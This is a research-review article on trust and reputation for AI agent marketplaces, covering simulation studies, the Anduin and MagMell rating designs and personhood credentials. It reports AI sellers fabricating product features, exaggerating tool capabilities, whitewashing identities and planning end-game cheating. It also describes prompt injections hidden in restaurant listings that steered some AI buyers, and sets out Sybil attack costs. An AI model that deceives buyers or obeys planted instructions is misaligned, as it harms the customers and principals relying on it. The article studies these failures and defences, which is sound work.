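A draft standard called ERC-8294 may also extend the Validation Registry. The Pocket Network Foundation announced on June 23, 2026, that it and its partners had submitted the draft (林, 2026, *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*). It would let a network of validators, rather than a single wallet address, check an agent's work. Clients could specify how many independent operators the validators must come from, to keep one operator from supplying them all. They would still need a way to tell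 whether operators with different names were really independent.

ERC-8294 would not change ERC-8004's existing contracts or its rules for feedback. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised their study in response to its comments. The October version still presents their recommendations as changes for a future revision of ERC-8004.

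## Simulated markets where AI agents buy, sell and rate

The public records of ERC-8004 show who rated which agent, but not whether a misleading score ever harmed a buyer. Researchers can study this in simulated markets, where they know which sellers are honest and can check every purchase against the truth. AI models play the buyers, the sellers or both.

In the six simulation studies below, the money is imaginary, the researchers invent the rules, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested. Four of the studies ran each setup only three to five times. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how AI agents can fail than of how often they fail in real markets.

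### How AI buyers respond to claims they can't check

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which AI assistants shop for customers and other AI agents represent businesses. If a customer wants a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, the assistant searches for restaurants, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. The businesses were all fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

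Some businesses then added manipulative text to their descriptions. One version claimed a Michelin listing and other honours, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted an invented review, and a third warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two more used prompt injection, planting instructions in text that an AI model will read. The basic one ordered assistants to choose that restaurant, and the stronger one told them not to contact its competitors. The team counted the payments each manipulative business received.

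| Model | Fake credentials and invented reviews | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Manipulator often received every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Many more payments to the manipulator | Manipulator often received every payment |
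| Qwen3-4B | Many more payments to the manipulator | Manipulator often received every payment |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases to judge.

A model that ignores fake credentials may still choose badly. In a separate test, every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, so a good reputation did little for a seller whose offer came second. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. The market also kept no record of past sales, so the assistants could not check a business's claims against its history.

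Claims of popularity can mislead more capable models when the options are close. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI models pick the best of five research papers, products or job candidates. In the research task, the best paper had high scores from human reviewers and the others had narrowly missed acceptance. The team then added a phrase such as "12k+ GitHub stars" to one of the weaker papers and checked how often the models still chose the best one. Other tests added a claim of high sales to a weaker product, or a prestigious affiliation such as MIT to a weaker paper.

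| Model | Accuracy before and after a claim of GitHub stars | Before and after a claim of high sales | Before and after a prestigious affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% → 67% | 86.5% → 62.5% | 92.5% → 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90% → 78% | 84% → 55.5% | 95% → 57% |
| GPT-4o | 94% → 86% | 86% → 66.5% | 94% → 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% → 69% | 89.5% → 71% | 85% → 68% |

The claim of GitHub stars cut accuracy by 8 to 25.5 percentage points. The paper reports an effect of 18.5 to 24.5 points for the sales claim, although its before and after figures for Gemini 3 Pro differ by 28.5 points.

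If two papers look almost equally good, a real following of 12,000 people is some evidence for the one that has it. The models' mistake was to believe the number without proof. An agent that looked up the project on GitHub could catch an outright lie, but it would still be fooled if the project's owner had bought fake stars.

The effect may also be much smaller when one option is clearly better. In the hiring task, the best candidate met all three requirements and the others met two. When the team changed the others to meet only one, GPT-4o chose correctly at least 98 per cent of the time, whatever the team added. That check included claims of authority but not of popularity. Warning GPT-4o about such tricks also reduced its loss of accuracy, from 8 points to 4.5 for GitHub stars and from 19.5 to 8.5 for sales.

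False claims about the product itself are even more effective. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, showed four models two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. When the false listing had one invented feature, Gemma 3 27B preferred it 80 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B preferred it at least 95 per cent of the time. A buyer who believes both listings will prefer the one that offers more, so careful reasoning is no protection unless the buyer has another source of information.

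### Whether AI buyers make good use of ratings

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested ratings from earlier customers in a simulated used-car market with 12 sellers, 12 buyers and 50 time steps. One deceiver ran up to nine of the sellers and gave them different writing styles. All the deceiver's cars were in poor condition, but the listings described them as being in better condition.

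A car in perfect condition was worth $50,000 to a buyer and a poor one was worth $5,000, so someone who paid $30,000 for a poor car described as good lost $25,000. After each purchase, the buyer could vote the seller up or down depending on how accurate the description was. A seller's rating was the share of upvotes among its last ten votes, and new sellers started at 0.8. Whenever one of the deceiver's identities fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced it with a new one at 0.8, a tactic called whitewashing. Buyers did not see sellers' names, so they could not recognise someone who had cheated them before.

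Gemini 3 Flash wrote the listings for every seller. The buyers used Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and each setup ran three times. The deceiver received less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue when it ran three sellers and 10 to 17 per cent when it ran nine.

These figures are far below the deceiver's share of the sellers, which was 25 per cent in the first case and 75 per cent in the second. The buyers must have turned down most of its offers. They also bought less overall, since bids fell from about ten per time step with three fake sellers to six with nine fake sellers. Honest sellers can therefore lose business in such a market even if the deceiver earns little.

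Honest sellers kept almost perfect ratings, while the deceiver's fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues conclude that buyers did not use this difference systematically. A buyer who insisted on a rating above 0.8 would have avoided nearly all of the deceiver's identities, including the new ones. But if every buyer had done this from the start, nobody would have bought anything, because honest sellers also began at 0.8.

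The evidence that buyers underused the ratings is incomplete. The team also ran markets with hidden ratings but published results only for markets with visible ratings. Comparing the two would show how much of the buyers' caution came from ratings rather than suspicious prices or descriptions.

Buyers did better with a prompt that listed typical prices for cars in each condition, warned that some sellers lie, and told them to weigh the seller's rating and their own past purchases. With six fake sellers and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer, this prompt cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30 per cent, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

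Training a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for the task made less difference, raising the share of fake sellers it detected from 88 to 92 per cent. The model was also very cautious about buying, and its rate of buying from honest sellers stayed between 17 and 33 per cent during training.

### Whether AI sellers cheat without being told to

In the used-car market, the researchers programmed the deceiver to cheat. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary AI sellers would exploit a rating system on their own. They had GPT-4o play ten sellers and ten buyers, who traded for ten rounds, and repeated this five times.

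Prices were fixed at $8 for a high-quality product, which cost $4 to make, and $3 for a low-quality one, which cost $2. A seller could earn $4 by selling a high-quality product, or $6 by selling a low-quality product as high-quality.

In every round, the researchers asked each seller five two-choice questions and counted one choice in each as a sign of intent to exploit the system. The sellers did not remember the questions afterwards.

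| Situation described in the question | Answer counted as exploitation | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| This is the final round, and your reputation will be deleted | Switch to low quality | 100% |
| Past fraud has earned you many bad reviews, but you can start again with a clean record | Reset your identity | 63.4% |
| The market has just opened, and buyers can't see your history | Sell low quality | 43.4% |
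| A high reputation is crucial to long-term success | Cut prices to gain one quickly | 23.2% |
| Buyers' feedback appears late | Act dishonestly until it does | 16.2% |

Lei and colleagues interpret the first result as showing that every seller planned to cheat at the end. But the question was hypothetical, and the answer the sellers chose mentioned low quality without saying they would lie about it. The other answer was to remain honest, which does suggest that low quality meant cheating. The sellers' written reasoning is better evidence, since they discussed deception much more in rounds eight to ten than earlier.

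The second question included a statement that the seller had committed fraud, whether or not it had. A seller with a ruined reputation has little reason to refuse when given permission to erase it. The 63.4 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many sellers would think of changing identity on their own.

Although nothing told the sellers to cheat, the main instructions also made cheating easy to think of. They told sellers that their sole objective was to maximise profit, that they could advertise any quality regardless of what they made, and how much they would earn from false advertising. The list of available actions included one to "refresh your brand reputation".

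The sellers' actions are more informative than their answers. Together, they reset their identities an average of 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller. About 26 per cent of the products they listed were low-quality but advertised as high-quality.

The sellers cheated much less than profit alone would have justified. The buyers had so much money that every product sold, so neither a bad rating nor a new identity affected a seller's sales. With a budget of $18 per round, a seller could earn $54 by making nine low-quality products and lying about them all, compared with $16 from four honestly described high-quality ones. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a seller interested only in profit would have cheated on every product in every round. GPT-4o may have behaved more honestly than its incentives favoured, or it may have acted on the suggestion in its instructions that better ratings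 could attract more buyers.

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI sellers exaggerate without being asked. The researchers used real products, namely ten tools that collect data about Amazon products and ten that collect data about Instagram accounts. An AI agent might use one to look up a product's bestseller rank. The researchers first tested every tool, so they knew which ones could answer each of 360 questions about Amazon and 360 about Instagram.

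Each tool then got an AI seller, which had 19 chances to rewrite the tool's description and usually used them. The seller had information about the tool's output, the claims in rival descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only stated aim was to get buyers to choose its tool more often in the next round, and its instructions did not mention honesty.

The researchers counted claims that a tool provides a type of data which it failed to return more than half the time. The original Amazon descriptions averaged 0.4 such claims. The average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 when the sellers were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and to 5.6 when they were Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several of the researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini.

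Mild exaggeration did little harm. The buyers, which used Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, never ended more than seven percentage points below their original success rate, and they ended above it in 11 of 16 markets. Detailed descriptions, even slightly inflated ones, helped them identify the useful tools.

The Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers did much more damage. They copied the most popular descriptions until the tools sounded alike, and buyers then picked the first tool on the list 61 to 79 per cent of the time. The lists were in random order, so this was little better than choosing at random. On Amazon questions, buyers' success rate fell from 89 to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent that random choice would achieve. On Instagram questions, it fell from 77 to 40 per cent. The most capable Amazon tool's share of choices fell from about 63 to 11 per cent.

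In a shorter test, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return made Gemini 3.8 Flash's exaggeration mild. Instructions were much less effective in Yang and colleagues' study, where sellers told both to be honest and to beat the competition still had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent. That study used older models and put more pressure on sellers to win, so it isn't clear which difference explains the result. A principal who wants to mislead buyers can also leave out the added sentence.

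The buyers in this experiment saw no ratings or usage figures, so they had to rely entirely on what sellers wrote. Tang, Bai and colleagues suggest that platforms publish a record of what each tool has returned. This record would come from the platform's own observations, so sellers and reviewers could not fake it with text alone. A dishonest seller might still try to improve it by sending its own tool many easy questions.

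### Stakes and penalties for false claims

Platforms can also try to make false claims unprofitable. Lei and colleagues tested a version of their market in which a seller could back a claim of high quality with an $8 stake. A cheated buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, cheating with a stake earns an average of

6 − 8p

dollars per product. This is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

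When stakes were available, the number of low-quality products sold as high-quality fell from about 46 per run to 14. Buyers' total gains nearly doubled, and sellers' profits also rose. The profit figures imply that no seller lost a stake. An average run had 364.6 honest high-quality sales at $4, 83 honest low-quality sales at $1 and 14 false ones at $6, which add up to exactly the reported profit of $1,625.40. Sellers may have cheated only on products without a stake, buyers may not have challenged them, or the profit figures may leave out lost stakes.

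The stakes worked less well after the sellers received a message about a price war, even though prices in the simulation could not change. Each run then had 8 false sales with stakes and 9.8 without. The simulation also settled every challenge correctly, whereas a real platform would need someone to decide who was right.

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for platforms that cannot check sellers' claims and have only customers' complaints to go on. A few customers of honest sellers complain by mistake, so one complaint does not prove fraud. In each round, their Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty (CARP) lowers a seller's reputation by

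c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is the rate the platform tolerates, and r is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform chooses c, which sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ, which makes the penalty heavier for sellers with better reputations. The platform penalizes trusted sellers more heavily because customers examine their claims less closely, so each false claim leads to fewer complaints.

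In the experiments, the complaint-rate limit τ was about 0.075 and λ was about 3.6. An honest seller with a complaint rate of 5 per cent is below the limit and loses nothing. A seller with a rate of 20 per cent is 0.125 above the limit and loses 0.35c if its reputation is 0.5, or 0.575c if its reputation is 1.

The team tested CARP with 30 AI merchants selling products from real brand catalogues. It repeated the simulation with 30 different selections of merchants and products for each of four models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 89 to 96 per cent under the other penalties. CARP also had the best overall results for customers and honest merchants with all four models.

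The penalty reduced dishonest merchants' sales, but alone it barely changed how much they lied. They became more honest only when they also received a short note after each fall in their reputation. The note suggested that they reconsider what might have caused the fall, and did not mention honesty. When merchants could remember the note for the rest of the run, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A general note sent at the same times had almost no effect.

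This is a serious limitation because the note belongs in the merchant's own instructions. A platform can impose a penalty, but it can't make a dishonest principal give its agent helpful advice. The comparison between CARP and the other penalties also assumed that every merchant received the note.

Yang and colleagues also told merchants to lie as much as they could without exceeding the tolerated complaint rate. The merchants misjudged the limit and lost reputation, but still misled 24 to 35 per cent of customers. A merchant that calculated the limit perfectly would avoid the penalty but could mislead only about 2 per cent.

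A formula generated the complaints, including random mistakes but no organised attacks. Suppose an honest seller has 200 customers and ten of them complain. Six more complaints from a rival's fake customers would raise the rate from 5 per cent to about 7.8 per cent, just above the limit, and every further complaint would add to the penalty. Because CARP penalises sellers with the best reputations most harshly, false complaints would damage them most. Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants and tests on a live platform to future research.

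## Ratings that make fake support expensive: Anduin and MagMell

Most of the scores described so far count everybody's opinion, so an attacker can raise them by adding fake opinions. Flow-based ratings count support only if it connects to someone the user already trusts. Two designs from November 2026 work this way. Anduin rates companies that sell services to AI agents, and MagMell rates researchers and their papers.

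### Scores that begin from a trusted account

The copying attack behind Cheng and Friedman's theorem fails when scores start from a particular account. In the earlier example, B, C and M all endorsed A, and M's owner copied the network to create A′, a twin with the same score. If scores start from B's endorsements, A gets credit because B endorses it, but A′ gets none because B has never endorsed A′ or anyone connected to it. According to Stannat and colleagues, Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric methods are Sybil-proof.

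Reputation scores can start from the user who asks or from a list that serves everybody. TraceRank, described in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025), uses a list. It gives some blockchain addresses a starting score based on outside information, and each payment passes some of the payer's score to the service. Payers with a score of zero add nothing, however many there are, which stops Sybils but also ignores real customers whom nobody has scored.

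If each buyer uses a personal starting point, buyers don't have to agree on a list. But two buyers can then see different scores for the same provider, so the provider has no single score to show to strangers.

### How Anduin rates a provider

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bases ratings on the public record of agents' x402 payments instead of on reviews. The team did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the currency of most of these payments. Circle would benefit if providers needed a history of such payments to attract customers.

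Anduin represents buyers and providers as a network. In the simplest version, the weight of a link between a buyer and a provider is the amount the buyer has paid that provider in the past 90 days. To rate a provider that a buyer has never used, Anduin looks for routes from the buyer to a provider it already pays, then to another customer of that provider, and then to the provider being rated.

Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $4 and is considering a map service. Two other customers have used both. Customer A paid each service $8, and customer B paid each $1. This creates two routes from the buyer to the map service, one through each customer.

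The basic score is the maximum flow, meaning the most money that could pass along the routes if no link carried more than its weight. The route through A could carry $4, limited by the buyer's own payment, and the route through B could carry $1. But both routes start with the same $4 link, so the map service scores 4. No candidate can score more than the buyer's total spending, and many reach that limit. In the team's tests, this version produced ties for 78 per cent of buyers.

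Ramji and colleagues therefore designed two looser versions. The summed version treats each shared customer separately, so the map service scores 4 + 1 = 5. If w(b, p) is the amount that buyer b has paid provider p, the score of candidate x is

Σ min(Σ min(w(b, p), w(c, p)), w(c, x)),

where the outer sum runs over the shared customers c and the inner sum over the providers that b already pays. The amplified version multiplies the buyer's link to the weather service by the number of its other customers who have also paid the candidate. Here there are two, so the $4 link widens to $8 and the map service scores 8.

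### Why paying oneself doesn't help

An attacker who moves money between its own wallets loses only the transaction fees, which Ramji and colleagues put at 1.7 cents per payment. Such payments defeat three simpler rankings:

- Usage: this ranking counts a provider's customers. An attacker can overtake a provider with 50 customers by paying itself from 51 wallets, at a cost of $0.87 in fees.
- Shared customers: this ranking counts only customers who also use one of the buyer's providers. Each Sybil must first make a tiny payment to such a provider. Overtaking a candidate with 20 shared customers takes 21 Sybils and 42 payments, or about $0.71 in fees.
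- Spending by shared customers: a single Sybil can make a tiny payment to the buyer's provider and then send $10,000 to the attacker's own service. The attacker keeps the $10,000 and loses a few cents.

In Anduin, the attacker has to spend money at providers the buyer already uses. Suppose a Sybil pays $3 to the weather service and $1,000 to the attacker's own map service. The attacker keeps the $1,000 but loses the $3, and the route can carry only $3. Using more Sybils doesn't help. If 300 of them pay the weather service one cent each, the total is still $3, and their 600 payments add about $10 in fees.

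Every route to the attacker's service must cross a link between one of the buyer's providers and a Sybil. If the Sybils have paid those providers m dollars in total, at most m dollars can flow across these links. Ramji and colleagues used this limit to prove that the attacker's score cannot exceed m in any of the three versions.

The proof overstates the attacker's cost by treating the m dollars as a pure loss. The weather service provides data in return for the $3, so an attacker that needs the data anyway gets the support at no extra cost. The formula also doesn't subtract refunds, and a single payment to the weather service can raise the attacker's score with every buyer who uses that service.

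### Tests on real payments

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that agents made on 16 blockchains over 157 days from March 23, 2026. They calculated ratings from the first 90 days, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. They could test only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, because most made no further payments in that time and most of the rest did not try a new provider that already had at least two customers. Anduin selected from an average of 381 candidates per buyer.

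The team also calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to rank its own provider first, or among the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
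| Anduin, basic | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version did slightly better, at 23.6 per cent, when the team used the logarithm of the amount paid. Ramji and colleagues contrast this with 3.7 per cent for usage, but ranking by the number of shared customers came much closer. It put the right provider first for 23.2 per cent of the 813 buyers, only about three buyers fewer. Anduin's real advantage is its resistance to attack. Taking first place costs an attacker the equivalent of 20 per cent of the buyers' combined spending, compared with 0.9 per cent when the ranking counts shared customers.

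Attacking the usage ranking would cost far less than the reported $217,539 if usage were measured as the paper defines it, by the number of different buyers. That sum would pay for 12.8 million fees, but the data contain only 136,646 buyers, so the test must have counted payments instead. An attacker could beat any provider on the number of buyers for about $2,300.

Attackers may not have to pay these fees. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies called facilitators submit x402 payments to the blockchain and pay the fee for the buyer. This could also weaken Anduin, because the version in the table adds 1.7 cents to the weight of every payment. A Sybil that sent the weather service 1,000 payments of a hundredth of a cent would spend 10 cents and gain a weight of $17.10. Weighting payments by their dollar amount alone would prevent this,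 and the amplified version was almost as accurate that way (22.5 per cent).

### How much protection 20 per cent gives a buyer

The 813 buyers spent $41,331 in the 90 days, or about $51 each, but a few large buyers account for most of it.

| Buyers attacked | Their combined spending | Cost of first place (amplified version) | Cost as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest buyer | $12,612 | $291 | 2.3% |
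| Largest 10 | $22,981 | $4,138 | 18.0% |
| Largest 79 | $37,566 | $5,490 | 14.6% |
| All 813 | $41,331 | $8,259 | 20.0% |

The other 734 buyers spent $3,765 in total, or about $5 each. Extending an attack from the largest 79 buyers to these 734 costs another $2,769, or less than $4 per buyer. That is far more than the fraction of a cent needed to move a typical ERC-8004 score on Base, but one successful fraud could easily cover that cost.

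The largest buyer is the most attractive target. An attacker could reach first place in that buyer's ranking for $291, and would profit if the buyer then spent more than that on a worthless service. Reaching the top 25 in all 813 buyers' rankings costs $554, or about 68 cents per buyer. This would be valuable if agents compared several providers before choosing.

### Payments as evidence of quality

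The test measured how well Anduin predicts a buyer's next purchase, not whether the buyer was satisfied with that purchase. In the data, 51 per cent of buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them, and a customer who felt cheated and never came back looks the same as one who needed the service only once.

Repeat business is better evidence of satisfaction. When Ramji and colleagues counted the different days on which a customer paid, the amplified version ranked the right provider first for 25.5 per cent of buyers, its best result. They left day counts out of the main attack tests because they could not put a dollar price on waiting. An attacker would have to wait for days, but could use hundreds of Sybils over the same period.

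Many x402 payments don't come from independent customers. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026. In 21 per cent, the money went back to the same wallet or stayed in a closed loop, and in another 64 per cent it moved within a group of linked wallets. Some of these groups may be platforms that hold wallets for real customers.

Anduin handles at least some of this activity well. Ling and colleagues found an operator whose 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to the operator's own service and none to outside sellers. A ranking by number of payments would put this service near the top, but in Anduin these wallets would not create a route from an outside buyer to the service.

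However, linked wallets make Anduin's accuracy harder to judge. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but not those between linked wallets. If an operator programmed some of the 813 buyers to use the same series of services, shared customers would predict those buyers' next purchases very well without showing that anyone valued the services.

A provider's good record may also come from a different service. Anduin rates a payment address, whatever its owner sells, so a provider that attracted customers with cheap weather data would keep its rating if it began to sell trading advice. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies a similar problem in ratings that estimate an agent's ability at one task partly from its record on related tasks. These estimates are weighted averages of success rates. Suppose an agent has never handled a payment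 but succeeded in its only attempt at an easier, related task. However little weight that task gets, it is the only evidence, so the agent's estimated success rate for payments is 100 per cent. It would rank above an agent that succeeded in 90 of 100 payment tasks and has no other record.

In one of Xia and Wang's tests, a single episode of this kind won the attacker work it could not do. The average gap in ability between the chosen agents and the best available ones rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1. Ignoring related tasks when an agent had no direct record limited the attack, but attackers could get around this rule at some cost.

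Anduin also has no way to record complaints. AgentValve records them and removes trust in response, so a malicious buyer could file false complaints to destroy trust between honest participants. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by requiring attackers to pay honest sellers first. If routes can have at most four links, attackers can destroy at most $3 of trust between honest participants for each dollar they pay honest sellers.

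### When a trusted provider is corrupt

Anduin's guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays. If the weather service is corrupt, it can return whatever the Sybils pay it. Ten Sybils could then each send $4 to the weather service and $4 to the attacker's map service, and the 20 payments would cost $0.34 in fees.

In the basic version, these routes could add no more than 4 to the map service's score, because the buyer's own $4 link limits them. The summed and amplified versions would give the service a score of 40, and every further Sybil would add another 4. Ramji and colleagues prefer the amplified version because it combines accuracy with a high attack cost, but it loses its protection in this situation. An attacker could create this situation by opening a useful service, earning the buyer's business honestly and then using that service to promote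 a fraudulent one.

The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker's provider. Amazon sellers already recruit real customers and refund their purchases, and an attacker could do the same with agents that have long payment histories. Each recruit would bring connections that the attacker did not have to pay for.

### Newcomers

A buyer with no payment history gets no ratings from Anduin, though one purchase is enough to start. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a list of approved providers. A new provider stays unrated until it attracts a customer who also uses one of the buyer's providers.

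Such customers may be scarce. Ling and colleagues found that most pairs of the 40 largest recipients of x402 payments on Base had no customers in common. A good provider whose customers buy only from it would be invisible to everyone outside that group. Even among the 813 buyers in Anduin's test, about 9 per cent next paid a provider not on their list of candidates.

AgentValve lets newcomers buy their first trust. A provider that pays a non-refundable $10 fee receives $10 of trust from one of the participants chosen at the start. A fraudster who then took $10 from a buyer and disappeared would only break even. An honest provider also loses the fee, but can earn more trust from satisfied customers.

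### MagMell

Under MagMell, Prost's design for scientific publishing, researchers would publish without prior review and readers would assess the papers afterwards. MagMell's scores also depend on trusted starting points. Prost adds rules that make identities hard to get and limit how much each one can do.

Anyone could open an account and read, but an account would need activation before it could have a reputation. To activate it, the owner could have a full member or an institution vouch for them, or provide proof of personhood. Someone without such connections could earn activation over 26 weeks through recognition from at least two research communities. There would be no entry fee, because Prost does not want to exclude researchers with little money.

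Members who vouch for a newcomer put some of their own reputation at stake for a year. They lose it if the network punishes the newcomer for collusion or for running Sybils. Each member can vouch for five people a year, and newcomers must wait 26 weeks before they can vouch for anyone.

The limit of five would not hold back a patient attacker for long. A dishonest member could bring in five Sybils, and half a year later those five could bring in 25 more. The stake is a stronger barrier because Sybils would have to earn reputation before they could risk it. But Prost has not decided how large the stake should be, so nobody can yet say how much effort adding a Sybil would take.

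Each identity has a reading budget of about 200,000 words a week, enough to assess 28 papers of 7,000 words. Prost's proposed minimum reading time for a paper of that length would be about 15 minutes. Each identity also has a writing budget, which limits how many words it can publish but not their quality.

Trust would spread from five separate groups of researchers. MagMell would choose most of these researchers by lot from members with good reputations, across different fields and types of institution. A fifth of the seats would be open to any full member, and a fifth of each group would change every year. An account's trust score would be the median of the five groups' results. If three honest groups gave an account 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and an attacker made the other two give it 1, the median would be 0.4. The attacker could not push the score above the highest honest result without capturing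 a third group.

MagMell ranks authors by their lowest score on several measures instead of their average. One measures recognition by other researchers, and others check for signs of manipulation. Authors in a citation ring gain recognition, but they also return one another's citations unusually often, which lowers their score on a manipulation measure and therefore their rank.

### Simulations of MagMell

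Nobody has built MagMell. Prost tested parts of it in simulations with invented researchers, papers and attacks, and none of the figures come from real data. The simulations did not test how to choose the trusted groups or whether vouching would deter Sybils.

The ranking rule worked well against the attacks that Prost tried. In one test, a newcomer with one strong paper received 20 citations from Sybils. The newcomer's rank fell by 60 percentage points under the weakest-measure rule but rose by about 15 under an ordinary average. Publishing five AI-generated papers still raised an author's rank by 0.8 to 3.1 points, but publishing 20 lowered it.

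Larger groups were harder to catch. Checks that flagged the most unusual 2 per cent of accounts mostly missed a coalition of 5 per cent of authors, because its members made one another look normal. The coalition's members ranked 34 points above honest authors of the same quality. Prost then added a fixed threshold for how often authors could return citations, which put the coalition 27 points below the honest authors. The simulated attackers followed fixed plans, and Prost has not yet run a planned test in which they adapt to the rules.

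This resistance makes the ranking of honest researchers less accurate. The correlation between rank and true quality was 0.51 under the weakest-measure rule and 0.62 under an average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the measures together and takes a root, gave a correlation of 0.57 and also lowered the attackers' rank in every case tested. Prost therefore doesn't claim that the weakest-measure rule is better than the geometric mean.

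MagMell has the same conflict between preventing whitewashing and treating newcomers fairly that Friedman and Resnick described. It would place a new identity at about the 27th percentile, so 23 per cent of honest researchers would rank higher if they abandoned their records and started again. A lower starting rank would give fewer people a reason to start again but would be harder on honest newcomers.

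Good newcomers could still rise quickly. Prost simulated a feed that reserved a tenth of all reading for the least-read papers. This raised the chance that an average newcomer's paper would get at least five readers within eight weeks from 5 to 51 per cent. Excellent newcomers reached the middle of the ranking in about ten weeks, while researchers whose good work went unrecognised for its first year took about 72 weeks to get there.

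Criticism is the least successful part of the design. Reviewers stake some of their reputation on each assessment and gain or lose depending on how other researchers later receive the paper. MagMell judges an assessment only after at least ten people from outside the reviewer's own field have later read the paper. In the simulation, criticised papers had an average of 1.4 such readers, compared with 79 for endorsed papers, and 98 per cent of honest criticisms were never judged. When the simulation reserved 15 per cent of everyone's reading for criticised papers, this share dropped to 81 per cent, but other work lost so much attention that the correlation between rank and quality fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

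## Credentials that tie accounts and agents to people

Anduin and MagMell make Sybils expensive to use. Credentials can instead limit how many accounts one person gets, or show who is behind each account. Someone deciding whether to trust an unknown AI agent may want to know four things.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is a distinct person behind this account? | A personhood credential | Who the person is |
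| Who answers for this agent? | A link between the agent and a legal identity | Whether that person or company is honest |
| Is this the same agent as before? | A lasting identifier that others can't copy | Whether its model or instructions have changed |
| Has it behaved well? | A record of its past dealings | What it will do next |

A fraudster can be a distinct person, register an agent under a real name and run it unchanged for a year while selling worthless data. Certificates can even attract untrustworthy applicants. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

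Knowing who is behind an agent makes a bad record harder to escape. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can stay honest, or cheat once and start again with a poor reputation or a new name. An agent with a better reputation has more future income to lose by cheating, but clients also entrust it with more money.

Suppose an agent earns $10 a day and holds $400 of its clients' money. If its principal can rebuild the business under a new name in 30 days, stealing the money gains $400 and costs $300 in lost income. If the market admits each principal only once, a principal who steals loses all later income, so anyone who expects to stay for more than 40 days does better by remaining honest.

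### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe how a personhood credential would work:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and has not already received a credential from it. The check relies on something AI cannot do remotely, such as appearing in person or getting a passport.
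2. The person keeps the credential on a phone or other device. The issuer stores as little identifying information as it can.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site that the person holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The credential expires, or the holder has to confirm it from time to time, which limits how long a thief or buyer can use it.

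The website also needs to recognise someone who comes back for a second account, so the device gives each site a different pseudonym for the holder. In a simplified version, it feeds the site's address and a secret number from the credential into a scrambling function. The result is the same on every visit to that site but different on every other site, so the site can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. The site cannot use the pseudonym to find the person's accounts elsewhere, and the issuer does not learn where people use their credentials.

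If Reddit had required such a credential and allowed one account per person, the Zurich researchers would have needed 34 people to open their 34 accounts. Those people could still have handed the accounts to AI models, because the credential proves only that a person signed up.

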